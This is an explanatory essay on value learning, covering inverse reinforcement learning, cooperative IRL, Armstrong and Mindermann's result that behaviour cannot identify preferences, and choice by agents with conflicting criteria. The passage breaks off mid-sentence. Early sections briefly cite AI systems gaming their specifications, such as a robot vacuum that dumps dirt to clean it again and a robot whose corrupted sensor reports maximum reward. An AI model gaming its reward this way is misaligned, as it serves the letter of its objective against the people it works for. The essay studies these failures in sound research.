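# Inferring how people judge outcomes: recovering human evaluation criteria from behaviour for value learning

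## What is a value learner looking for when it watches people?

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that studies how an AI system, called a value learner, could work out what people value from evidence, usually their behaviour, and then act on the result. The alternative is for designers to write down the values themselves and build a machine that pursues whatever they wrote. De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that researchers mainly try to infer values from behaviour, even though people care about much more than their actions can show.

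Behaviour is useful to a value learner only if something worth learning lies behind it. One candidate is the way people judge outcomes. A driver choosing between two roads home imagines, however dimly, how each trip would go, and prefers one. The rules behind such judgements are rough and often unconscious. Each rule is an evaluation criterion, and the hope is that a machine could recover people's criteria by watching them choose.

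### Why infer values at all

People are bad at stating objectives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the action of cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Requests that any person would understand are no easier to formalise. Taylor et al. (2016) consider the instruction to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, and report that naive attempts to specify such goals usually encourage unintended behaviour. In an abstract published in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, Nate Soares writes that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the formal specification could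 match human intentions poorly.

Rohin Shah argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, but that machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses down to the right one, given data. So perhaps data about people could supply the specification.

A machine could also copy people without any theory of what they value. Researchers call this imitation learning, and it may be enough when the aim is to do a job as well as a person does. Paul Christiano, in a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person, because the model reproduces the person's mistakes along with everything else. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

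Copying also gives little guidance when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an economic study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past purchases cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used data on how Danes bought and traded cars under the high tax to estimate what they wanted from a car, then predicted how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had this ability to apply preferences to new circumstances in mind when they called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

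### The vocabulary, on a drive home

A woman drives home from work every evening. She can take the motorway, which is fast unless it jams, or a slower road along the river.

A state is a situation she can be in, described by her location, the time and the traffic. An action is something she can do in a state, such as turning off at the next junction. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows when she takes an action in a given state. They can involve chance, since the motorway jams at half past five on some days and runs freely on others. Her policy is what she would do in each state, including states she has not met yet.

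Reward is the worth credited to a state or an action in itself, apart from what follows from it. A minute in a queue might carry a small negative reward, a view of the water a small positive one, and arriving home a large one. An ideal agent maximises the total over the whole trip, so it will accept a dull stretch now to arrive earlier. Real drivers fall short of this. The planner is whatever turns a person's criteria into behaviour, including her biases and limits. This driver's planner relies on habit, a vague memory of last week's traffic, and whatever attention she has left at the end of the day.

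Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects a lot of it. Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Inferring reward from behaviour requires some assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Here the assumption is optimality, meaning that the planner makes no mistakes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes this requirement explicit by including in the problem statement a "model of behavior" that the algorithm must invert.

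A flawless planner is a poor model of anyone who sometimes takes the wrong road. The usual replacement is a noisily rational one (researchers also say Boltzmann-rational), which chooses better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. In the form Rawat and Rust give, the probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, and Q(s,a) stands for all the reward she can expect if she takes action a now and carries on from there. The number σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the river road scores 2 and the motorway 1. With σ at 1, she takes the river road on about 73% of evenings. With σ at 0.25 the figure is 98%, and with σ at 10 it is 52%, which is close to tossing a coin. Inverse reinforcement learning reads the formula from right to left. An observer who counts 73 river evenings in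 a hundred, and who assumes that σ is 1, concludes that the river road is worth about one point more to her.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the driver always picks the best option, but her choices look random to the analyst because she can see things that the analyst cannot. The formula gives the same probabilities whether the 27 motorway evenings were mistakes or she had a good reason for each of them.

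The method works at scale on a problem very like this one. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips in Google Maps data to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of the method so far.

### Heuristics for judging outcomes

In all of this, an observer posits a reward to explain the driver's behaviour, and that reward need not correspond to anything in the driver's head. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) starts instead from how an agent makes decisions internally. The username belongs to Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at MIRI according to Arbital's *Patrick LaVictoire*. He calls the post a half-formed idea from discussions within MIRI. It opens with a toy agent that acts on the majority verdict of three preference orderings, then says that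 a human brain is not even that simple.

People do some reasoning about consequences, so their thinking arguably includes heuristics for evaluating how desirable outcomes would be overall. A value learner should infer those heuristics and take them into account.

The premise that people do some reasoning about consequences is hard to dispute, mostly because it is such a weak claim. orthonormal attaches a joking "citation needed" to it. A driver weighing up two roads is plainly comparing outcomes in some way, but one who has gone the same way for ten years may not be comparing anything, in which case her turns don't reflect a current judgment about outcomes. The premise therefore gives the learner something to find, but doesn't establish how much of people's behaviour it would explain.

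orthonormal then lists what a learner cannot take for granted about these heuristics. People may not pick the action that scores best. The scores and the choices will correlate strongly in some conditions, orthonormal allows, but a learner cannot treat each choice as the winner of a contest. The driver may judge the river road better and still find herself on the motorway, because her hands know the way. Noisy rationality allows for lapses, but only random ones, and habit is not random. Christiano makes the same complaint about the error models in use: people are "not rational agents with some noise on top".

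People's choices also change as they learn, which is another reason choices can differ from judgements. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres while discovering what she likes, then settles on thrillers. A recommender that assumes she liked everything she chose early on will misjudge her. The paper proves that if an observer can assume only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can learn to match her best action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards that make it best.

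A learner also cannot assume what kind of thing the scores attach to. The driver might use a state criterion, which scores situations however they came about, so that being home by six is good and sitting in a queue is bad. Or she might use an action criterion, which scores taking a given action in a given state (an action-state pair), as when leaving the motorway the moment the traffic slows just seems right to her. Both can produce the same turn at the same junction. orthonormal does not favour either, and says only that the learner should not presume an answer.

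The last item on the list is that the heuristics may not use all the important information in what the person observed. The driver heard on the radio that the bridge was closed, but she judged the river road as if she hadn't. This is nearly the reverse of the economists' assumption that the person knows more than the analyst and uses everything she knows. Here the observer may know more than the driver, or may be unable to tell which of the facts available to the driver affected her choice. The list in the post ends with "etc.", so orthonormal evidently did not think it complete.

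### Necessary, not sufficient

In parentheses, orthonormal adds that inferring the heuristics seems necessary but not sufficient. orthonormal doesn't explain why, but the reasons are not hard to think of.

A learner without the criteria has only the policy, which mixes aims with mistakes, so it can only copy the driver. This is why Christiano says of inverse reinforcement learning that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought". That model determines which behaviours the machine should keep.

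Even a complete and accurate list of the driver's criteria would include some that she might disown. For example, she may be drawn to whichever road is moving when she looks at it, even on evenings when she knows the other is quicker. The list would not settle whether a machine planning her route should act on that pull, how it should weigh criteria that conflict, or how it should apply a rule of thumb she formed on two familiar roads to a journey unlike any she has made. Christiano doubts that there is always an answer, since it is unclear what a "perfect" human would do. orthonormal writes that the learner should take the heuristics "into account", which is much weaker than maximising them.

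### Two grounds for hope

In the post's diagram of coloured boxes, the learner has to figure out the contents of a red box from blue ones. orthonormal says this is not as hopeless as it seems, assuming that the mapping from observations to actions approximately factors as the diagram shows, and that the diagram's orange boxes have been "at least somewhat selected for performance".

Factoring a driver's behaviour into stages would help a value learner look for her criteria separately. If noticing the traffic, judging the roads and turning the wheel are roughly distinct stages, fog can impair her noticing and tiredness her steering without changing how she judges the roads. A learner that saw her drive in fog, in clear weather, when rested and when exhausted could look for what stayed the same. If her behaviour came from one undivided process, there might be no criteria to isolate.

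Selection helps in another way. Suppose the driver mostly avoids queues. She may dislike them and be fairly good at avoiding them, or she may love them and be extraordinarily bad at finding them. If the machinery around her criteria works tolerably well, the learner can discard the second explanation. Some assumption of this kind looks hard to do without, given the result in Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

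Both assumptions carry qualifiers, "approximately" and "at least somewhat", and the post offers evidence for neither. The second also leaves open what kind of performance was selected for. If evolution did the selecting, Christiano's warning applies: the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone building a value learner wants to find. Selection makes it plausible that the machinery is competent, but does not guarantee that this competence serves the person's own criteria.

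### What cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes

orthonormal's closing remark is that the task lies far beyond what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, would be able to infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed CIRL the year before, as a repair to two flaws in the plain version.

Plain inverse reinforcement learning has two flaws. First, a robot that learned a person's reward function and adopted it as its own would, after watching her make coffee for a few mornings, try to get coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the second flaw, which is that the method assumes the robot watches passively and the human acts as an expert in isolation,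 ignoring the robot's need to learn. Someone who wants help making coffee explains the steps and shows the robot where the spare supplies are, rather than just making the coffee efficiently while it watches.

CIRL therefore describes a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. Only the human knows the parameters that fix the reward function, but both know the initial probability of each possible set of parameters. Because the robot's ignorance reduces the reward they both receive, the human has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn.

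Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the effect with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49 and she considers only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint solution she does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert acting in isolation would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An observer who assumed she was acting in isolation would therefore wrongly infer that her θ is 0.5.

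The effect also appeared in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply maximized the reward, on all three measures that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used. However, an algorithm that knew the true reward played the human's part.

CIRL and the 2017 post differ on that last detail. CIRL's definition lets the human follow any policy, so it does not strictly require her to be rational. But she always knows the reward parameters, which never change, and in the solutions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study, she pursues the reward competently and in perfect coordination with the robot. They concede that programming both players to follow such a plan is infeasible in reality. They treat noisy choice only as a variation on expert behaviour.

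orthonormal does not spell out the objection, and on one count CIRL is less exposed than the remark suggests, since its reward function can depend on actions as well as states. (Whether that covers a person who scores an action by where it tends to lead is another matter.) On the other two counts the criticism holds. A person with rough, half-conscious criteria does not know her own reward parameters, and she may fail to act on her criteria without meaning to teach anybody anything. When the driver hears that the bridge is closed and sets off along the river regardless, a robot that models her as CIRL's solutions do can conclude that she likes the detour, that she is trying to tell it something, or, if it allows for noise, that she slipped at random. It has no way to represent a judgement that left the radio report out.

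## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person values?

*Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann) shows that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to reveal what a person values. The paper supposes that an observer knows the dynamics of the world and the person's entire policy. This observer can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching, but still cannot tell what the person wants. A value learner that misreads a driver may therefore keep doing so even after it observes more evenings, more roads and more drivers.

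No real observer knows an agent's whole policy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour in one environment only partly determines behaviour in another, even when an AI system chooses optimally by its own model of the world and the observer can see its successes. In the paper's example, a medical AI knows the effect of every treatment on its usual patients. Two different internal models fit everything it has done, yet they favour opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, which removes this difficulty but not the one they identify.

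### Any reward fits any behaviour

A reward R here gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's observed policy π if p(R) = π. Each compatible pair is one possible decomposition of the person's behaviour, and the learner tries to find the right pair and take R from it.

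Compatibility puts no restriction on the reward R. If the planner p returns π whatever reward it receives, then p(R) = π for every R, so the pair is always compatible. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Compatibility hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that yields π for some reward belongs to a compatible pair.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem only by assuming a planner in advance, such as a noisily rational one, and nothing in a driver's choices justifies that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

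### One cake, three explanations

A man eats a slice of cake every evening. His friends would say that he likes cake and wants to stay healthy, but has poor self-control after dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other decompositions, which they call degenerate, and all three account for every slice he eats.

One possible explanation combines a reward of zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which produces the same actions whatever the reward. In this case the man wants nothing, and he eats cake in the evening only because his planner is fixed to produce that action.

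Another account uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the man does in each state and 0 for anything else. Eating the cake scores 1 and leaving it scores 0, so he eats it, and by the same rule nothing he does is ever a mistake.

The last explanation reverses both the planner and the reward. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. Under this explanation, he hates eating cake and eats it because he always does what he hates.

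A machine that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything for him. One that adopted the greedy reward would bring him cake every evening he would have eaten it, whatever his doctor had told him, and one that adopted the anti-greedy reward would hide the cake.

The greedy decomposition scores actions. It rewards eating cake in the evening, whatever situation that leads to. An action criterion has a separate entry for each action in each state, so it can encode a complete policy. A learner that may use any action criterion can therefore always explain what a person did by assuming he wanted to do it, and no behaviour could count against that explanation.

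Allowing only state criteria would help only partly. A greedy planner could no longer tell the actions in a state apart, because they would all have that state's score. But Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that rewards for states can stand in for rewards for actions if the description of a state is rich enough. For example, if "has just eaten cake" is a state, the trick works again for a planner that looks one step ahead. The restriction also does not rule out the indifferent planner, whose zero reward is already a state criterion.

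### How badly can a wrong guess turn out?

Perhaps a machine that cannot identify the reward could still choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Regret measures how far a policy falls short. For a policy π, a reward R and a starting state s, it is

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s),

where V*(s) is the highest long-run value that any policy could obtain under R, and V^π(s) is what π obtains.

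Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on such hedging. They studied agents whose reward signal may be corrupt, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. If any corruption is possible, then for every policy the robot could follow, there is some true reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to value learning by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the ideal behaviour.

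The cake example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a machine decides whether to serve cake on each of ten evenings. Either an evening with cake is worth 1 and an evening without it 0, or the other way round. If the machine serves cake on k evenings, it collects k in the first case and 10 − k in the second. The best policy would collect 10 in either case, so the two possible regrets are 10 − k and k. They add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Serving cake every other evening guarantees a regret of exactly 5, which is the best guarantee any policy can give, while serving it every evening risks a regret of 10. The general proof pairs every reward with its reverse in the same way.

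This bound applies to the worst case. A machine with good reason to treat one reward as much more likely than its reverse could do far better in expectation, so the learner needs some way to rank the decompositions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The three degenerate decompositions look contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether Occam's razor, the scientific preference for simple explanations, would rule them out. They measure simplicity by description length (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. The razor then favours the compatible pair with the shortest program.

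Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any program for a compatible planner and reward into a program for the policy π. So no program for a compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.

Turning the policy π into a degenerate planner-reward pair takes just as little extra code. The indifferent planner needs only the instruction "ignore the reward and return π", paired with a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a reward that scores 1 if π would take the action and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added.

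Whatever the simplest compatible pair is, we can extract its policy and build a degenerate pair from that policy. The degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant, c, which covers the added instructions. If the cake eater's policy took a billion bits to describe and the instructions a few hundred, the degenerate pairs would be within a few hundred bits of the simplest pair.

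A similar argument shows that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward R from its negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So if the friends' account of the man fits his behaviour, so does an account in which he wants the opposite of everything they think he wants and his planner is reversed to match. The two accounts differ by only a couple of minus signs, so a learner can hardly use simplicity to choose between them.

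Those results have been proved, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. By "reasonable" they mean in line with human judgements about rationality, and they suspect that anyone who could define that precisely would already have solved the problem.

Their case for the conjecture starts with the amount of detail a reasonable decomposition needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. For example, the cake eater's regret is zero under the indifferent and greedy versions, and exactly 1 per evening under the anti-greedy one.

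Judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one way to split behaviour into values and rationality therefore adds information about who is judging. People have studied human rationality for several thousand years without finding a simple account of it.

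But much of this shows only that the reasonable decomposition is complex. The conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour, and human behaviour is complex too. If a brain contains something like goals and something like a flawed planner, describing those might be the shortest way to describe what the person does. The degenerate pairs would then consist of that same description plus a wrapper, and so be slightly longer. The argument from variation between judges is harder to answer, because the man's behaviour doesn't contain facts about the judge. The conjecture could still be false, but the result about opposites doesn't depend on it.

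### Would another measure of simplicity help?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable decomposition is written "0" and every other pair is enormously long, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim fails there. Translating a program between two languages adds at most a constant to its length, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the theorem to languages in which the building instructions are short, and leave what counts as short to intuition. This seems a mild restriction, since ordinary programming languages need only a few lines to flip a sign or search for a maximum.

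Dependence on language is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to rely on Occam's razor. The usual way of turning length into probability halves the odds for each extra bit, so the reasonable decomposition would be about a thousand times likelier than a rival if it were only ten bits shorter. But that advantage can vanish in another, equally ordinary language. Whether a reward or its negative is shorter depends on which one the language writes without minus signs, regardless of how the man behaves towards the cake.

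Description length also ignores running time, and the greedy pair looks slow because it has to work out the man's choice again for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann tried measures that penalise slow programs. These don't penalise the indifferent pair. They don't penalise the greedy pair either if the planner may read the reward's source code, because it can then find the policy inside and run it once. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, since the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

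*Preferences as an instinctive stance* quotes a different objection from a commenter called Veedrac, who suggested that simplicity may fail to separate two abstract pairs but would separate "a physical person optimizing competently for a good outcome" from one who is systematically bad at pursuing a bad outcome. The post replies that having certain preferences is an interpretation an observer adopts, not a fact about the person. The objection faces a difficulty even if one doesn't accept that view, because both descriptions are of the same brain, so a short account of the brain favours neither.

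### What could the structure of the mind add?

A learner might infer a person's values better if it could assume that behaviour is produced in separate stages, one of them for judging outcomes, and that natural selection has made the other stages fairly competent.

Factoring counts against the indifferent decomposition, which puts everything into the planner, and the greedy one, which puts everything into the reward, but it does not determine the sign of the reward. The man still eats his cake if the judging stage gives every outcome the opposite score and the next stage seeks low scores instead of high ones.

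Selection is evidence about the sign of the reward, because it makes a planner that reliably picks the worst option unlikely. But selection alone fits the greedy decomposition very well, because its planner performs perfectly. The two assumptions are therefore more useful together. Even then, they don't resolve Christiano's worry, shared by Armstrong and Mindermann, that selection served evolution's goals and not the person's.

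Both assumptions concern what happens inside a person's head, which a policy does not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what knowing a person's internal reasoning might add. Alice holds a full house and will beat Bob unless he has the two remaining tens. The odds are against that, but he is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The call is the same in both cases, but we could tell from her algorithm whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

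That works only if the variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one, and the variables in a brain have no labels. Even a complete and readable algorithm can fail to show what an agent values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. Pressing the switch might represent coercive brain surgery, a release from tedious social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys.

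### How do people read each other, then?

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and lapses, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. The friends who diagnosed weak self-control were already using some of these assumptions.

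*Preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests that evolution gave people a capacity for empathy, which models other creatures as human, and shaped it together with the goals people use it to infer. People can therefore easily attribute familiar goals to a neighbour, and doing so predicts the neighbour's behaviour fairly well. The same capacity once made "Thor is angry" seem a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism. For a machine without this capacity, the familiar description of a person's goals would be long and arbitrary.

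This explains why people agree on a reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is correct. It also fits slightly poorly with the evidence for the conjecture, which stresses how much people's judgements differ. Presumably people have enough in common to agree that the cake eater doesn't hate cake, but not enough to agree on whether his evening slice is a mistake.

### The older ambiguity about perfectly rational agents

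Researchers have known since the first work on inverse reinforcement learning that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the agent never errs. Rawat and Rust count this among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward does not change which options the agent prefers. But some of it matters when circumstances change. For example, a driver who always takes the river road may love the view or hate the motorway, and we could tell which only by seeing what the driver chooses when a third road is available. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for a noisily rational agent in one known environment, where behaviour determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the state.

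If an observer could watch a perfectly rational agent under all possible dynamics, only harmless ambiguity about its reward would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when the agent's rationality is unknown, watching it in many tasks need not help. The rewards that still fit its behaviour include exact opposites, so choosing the wrong one can be disastrous even in familiar surroundings.

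### When a bias looks like a different world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a related problem in a setting where the observer knows how the person chooses but not what the person has experienced. The person repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. Before each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, then take the option with the highest draw. A biased person follows the same procedure but misperceives some of the results.

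Suppose four cafés serve a good slice of cake 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, which are the success rates of the options in one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations. A biased customer registers a good slice as good 75% of the time and a bad slice as good 15% of the time, so the cafés seem to him to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased customer in a town where those are the true rates would register the same results with the same probabilities, so he would form the same beliefs and make the same choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two customers produce identical patterns of choice, however long anyone watches. Classifiers that they trained on simulated choices were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

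The bias can even reverse the order of the options. In another simulation, the customer registers good results as good 30% of the time and bad results as good 80% of the time. This customer drifts towards the worst café, and their choices look exactly like those of an unbiased customer who has found the best one. An observer who could see how the slices turned out could tell the two apart, so the observer goes wrong here because they lack information about the world.

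Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere. They consider confirmation bias, in which the more confident a person is in an option, the more readily he mistakes its failures for successes. The observer arranges a run of failures at the café the customer trusts. An unbiased customer soon goes elsewhere, while a biased one keeps coming back. If the customer starts out confident enough, the observer can tell the two cases apart as reliably as he likes with a finite run of failures. In simulations, telling them apart well took 16 rounds when the observer also chose the café, and 27 when the customer chose freely.

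Intervention does not expose every bias. If a customer sometimes misses a good slice but never mistakes a bad one for good, he registers the arranged failures just as an unbiased customer would, so the test does not detect his bias. Whether passive watching could detect confirmation bias is still an open question. Biechy and colleagues have not tried the method on people. They think sixteen failures in a row would drive real users away, and that outright fabrication of outcomes should be forbidden.

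Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also holds when researchers can intervene, because it assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do after any run of bad slices. The test works by comparing two planners that the researchers specified in advance, both for people who want good cake. Without that restriction, an observer who saw a man keep returning to a café that served him bad cake could just as well conclude that he likes bad cake.

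## What does a person with several conflicting criteria look like from outside?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the person's planner, which is the process that turns their criteria into choices. The toy agent that opens orthonormal's post has a very simple planner, so it is a good case for seeing how much exact knowledge of the planner would help.

The agent knows which outcome each action leads to, so choosing an action means choosing an outcome. It has three criteria, each ranking all the outcomes from best to worst. If one option comes out ahead on at least two of the three, the agent always takes it. Otherwise it picks at random. orthonormal describes this agent as a "moral democracy".

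A person with several conflicting criteria can make choices that form a cycle. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and cares about rent, light and distance to work. From best to worst, she ranks three flats x, y, z on rent; y, z, x on light; and z, x, y on distance. Between x and y she takes x, which is cheaper and nearer. Between y and z she takes y, which is cheaper and brighter. Between z and x she takes z, which is brighter and nearer. She has a good reason for each choice, but no single score for each flat could reproduce all three choices, since x would have to score more than y, y more than z, and z more than x.

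### Three good swaps and a worse flat

Cycles can also cost her something. Here are her rankings of four other flats.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent | x | y | b | a |
| 2. Light | a | x | y | b |
| 3. Distance | b | a | x | y |

Flat x is cheaper, brighter and nearer than flat y. Suppose she lives in x and the letting agency offers her flat a, which is brighter and nearer, so she moves. The agency then offers flat b, which is cheaper and nearer than a, and she moves again. Finally it offers y, which is cheaper and brighter than b, and she moves there. Each move improved two of the three criteria, but her last flat is worse than her first on all three.

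Even when she sees all four flats (x, y, a and b) at once, she has no clear favourite. Flat x is best on rent, a on light and b on distance, and each of the four loses to at least one other when she compares them in pairs. She therefore picks at random and takes y a quarter of the time.

orthonormal suggests a test for a value learner that observes such an agent. If all three criteria rank X above Y, the learner should not bring about Y when it could have brought about X. This unanimity test asks for very little. It doesn't require the learner to decide how much rent matters compared with light, and it applies only where the criteria agree. (It does assume that all three deserve a say, which is a separate question.)

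Imitation fails even this test. A machine that copied her choice from the full list would put her in y one time in four, and one that copied her decisions about swaps would always put her there, even though it could have left her in x.

### The margin of the vote

Suppose instead that y is brighter than x, so that her ranking on light is a, y, x, b. The criteria no longer agree that x is better than y, but x is still better on rent and distance, so she still chooses it over y. No other comparison changes, because x and y have only traded adjacent places in one ranking. All six of her pairwise choices are therefore the same as before.

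A learner that watched her choose between pairs of flats would therefore never find out whether her criteria agreed about x and y, even if it knew her decision rule. Her choice shows which flat won, but not whether it won by three criteria to none or by two to one.

Larger menus might reveal the difference, depending on how we read the post's rule that the agent acts when an option "dominates the others according to at least two of the preference orderings". This could mean that the same two criteria must both rank the option first on the menu, or that the option must beat each rival on a majority of the criteria, which can be a different pair for each rival. The two readings agree whenever there are only two options.

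They can disagree when there are three. On the menu {x, y, b}, the original rankings put x first on both rent and light, so she takes x on either reading. With the changed ranking, x is first on rent, y on light and b on distance. If two criteria must share a favourite, she is deadlocked and picks at random, which a learner could notice. If head-to-head wins are enough, x still beats both y and b, so she takes x.

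On the head-to-head reading, her choice from any menu depends only on her pairwise choices, so the two versions of her would behave identically everywhere, and a learner could not tell them apart even with a complete record of her policy. On the shared-favourite reading, the learner can sometimes tell them apart, but not always. If x and y were the only flats in town, no menu could reveal the margin.

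### How to pass the test without knowing the margin

The learner can still avoid y. X beats Y if she picks X when offered a choice between them. X covers Y if X beats Y and everything that beats X also beats Y. A learner that never brings about a covered option always passes the unanimity test.

Suppose all three criteria rank X above Y. Then X beats Y. If another option Z beats X, at least two criteria rank Z above X. Those criteria also rank X above Y, so they rank Z above Y, and Z beats Y as well. X therefore covers Y. This means every option that fails the unanimity test is covered, and the learner can find the covered options from pairwise choices alone.

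In the example, only a beats x, and a also beats y, so x covers y. Nothing covers x, a or b, and the learner may choose any of them.

Miller (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, explains that covering is transitive and that two options can never cover each other. A finite menu therefore always has at least one option that nothing covers, so there is always something left to choose. The idea comes from the study of games and voting, where the rankings belong to voters. *Split Cycle* (2020) traces covering to work by Gillies in 1959 and the set of uncovered options to Fishburn in 1977 and Miller in 1980.

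The learner also avoids y when y is the brighter flat and the criteria disagree, because it can't tell which case it is in. *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* (Brandt, Geist and Harrenstein, 2016) shows that when an observer knows only which option wins each pairwise vote, the uncovered options are exactly the ones sure to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better by some rankings and worse by none. The result allows any number of rankings. A learner that knew there were exactly three could sometimes be sure that a covered option is Pareto optimal too.

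The learner must also look far enough ahead. If it considers only the two flats in each offer, it will accept all three swaps, because in a menu of two the winner covers the loser. To pass the test, it has to compare all the flats it could end up with, and notice before the first swap that it could stay in x.

The proof also relies on data without ties. Real people are sometimes indifferent between options, and when ties are possible, definitions of covering that were equivalent without them can give different results. Miller lists ten such definitions.

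### Do people choose like this?

Kenneth May, a mathematician, ran an experiment that fits the toy agent almost exactly. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, presented only in pairs, and did not allow ties. Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann (2014) describe the candidates in *Stable marriage with general preferences*. Candidate x was the most intelligent and had a comfortable income, but was plain-looking. Candidate y was the best looking and also bright, but had little money. Candidate z was the richest, and was good-looking and reasonably intelligent.

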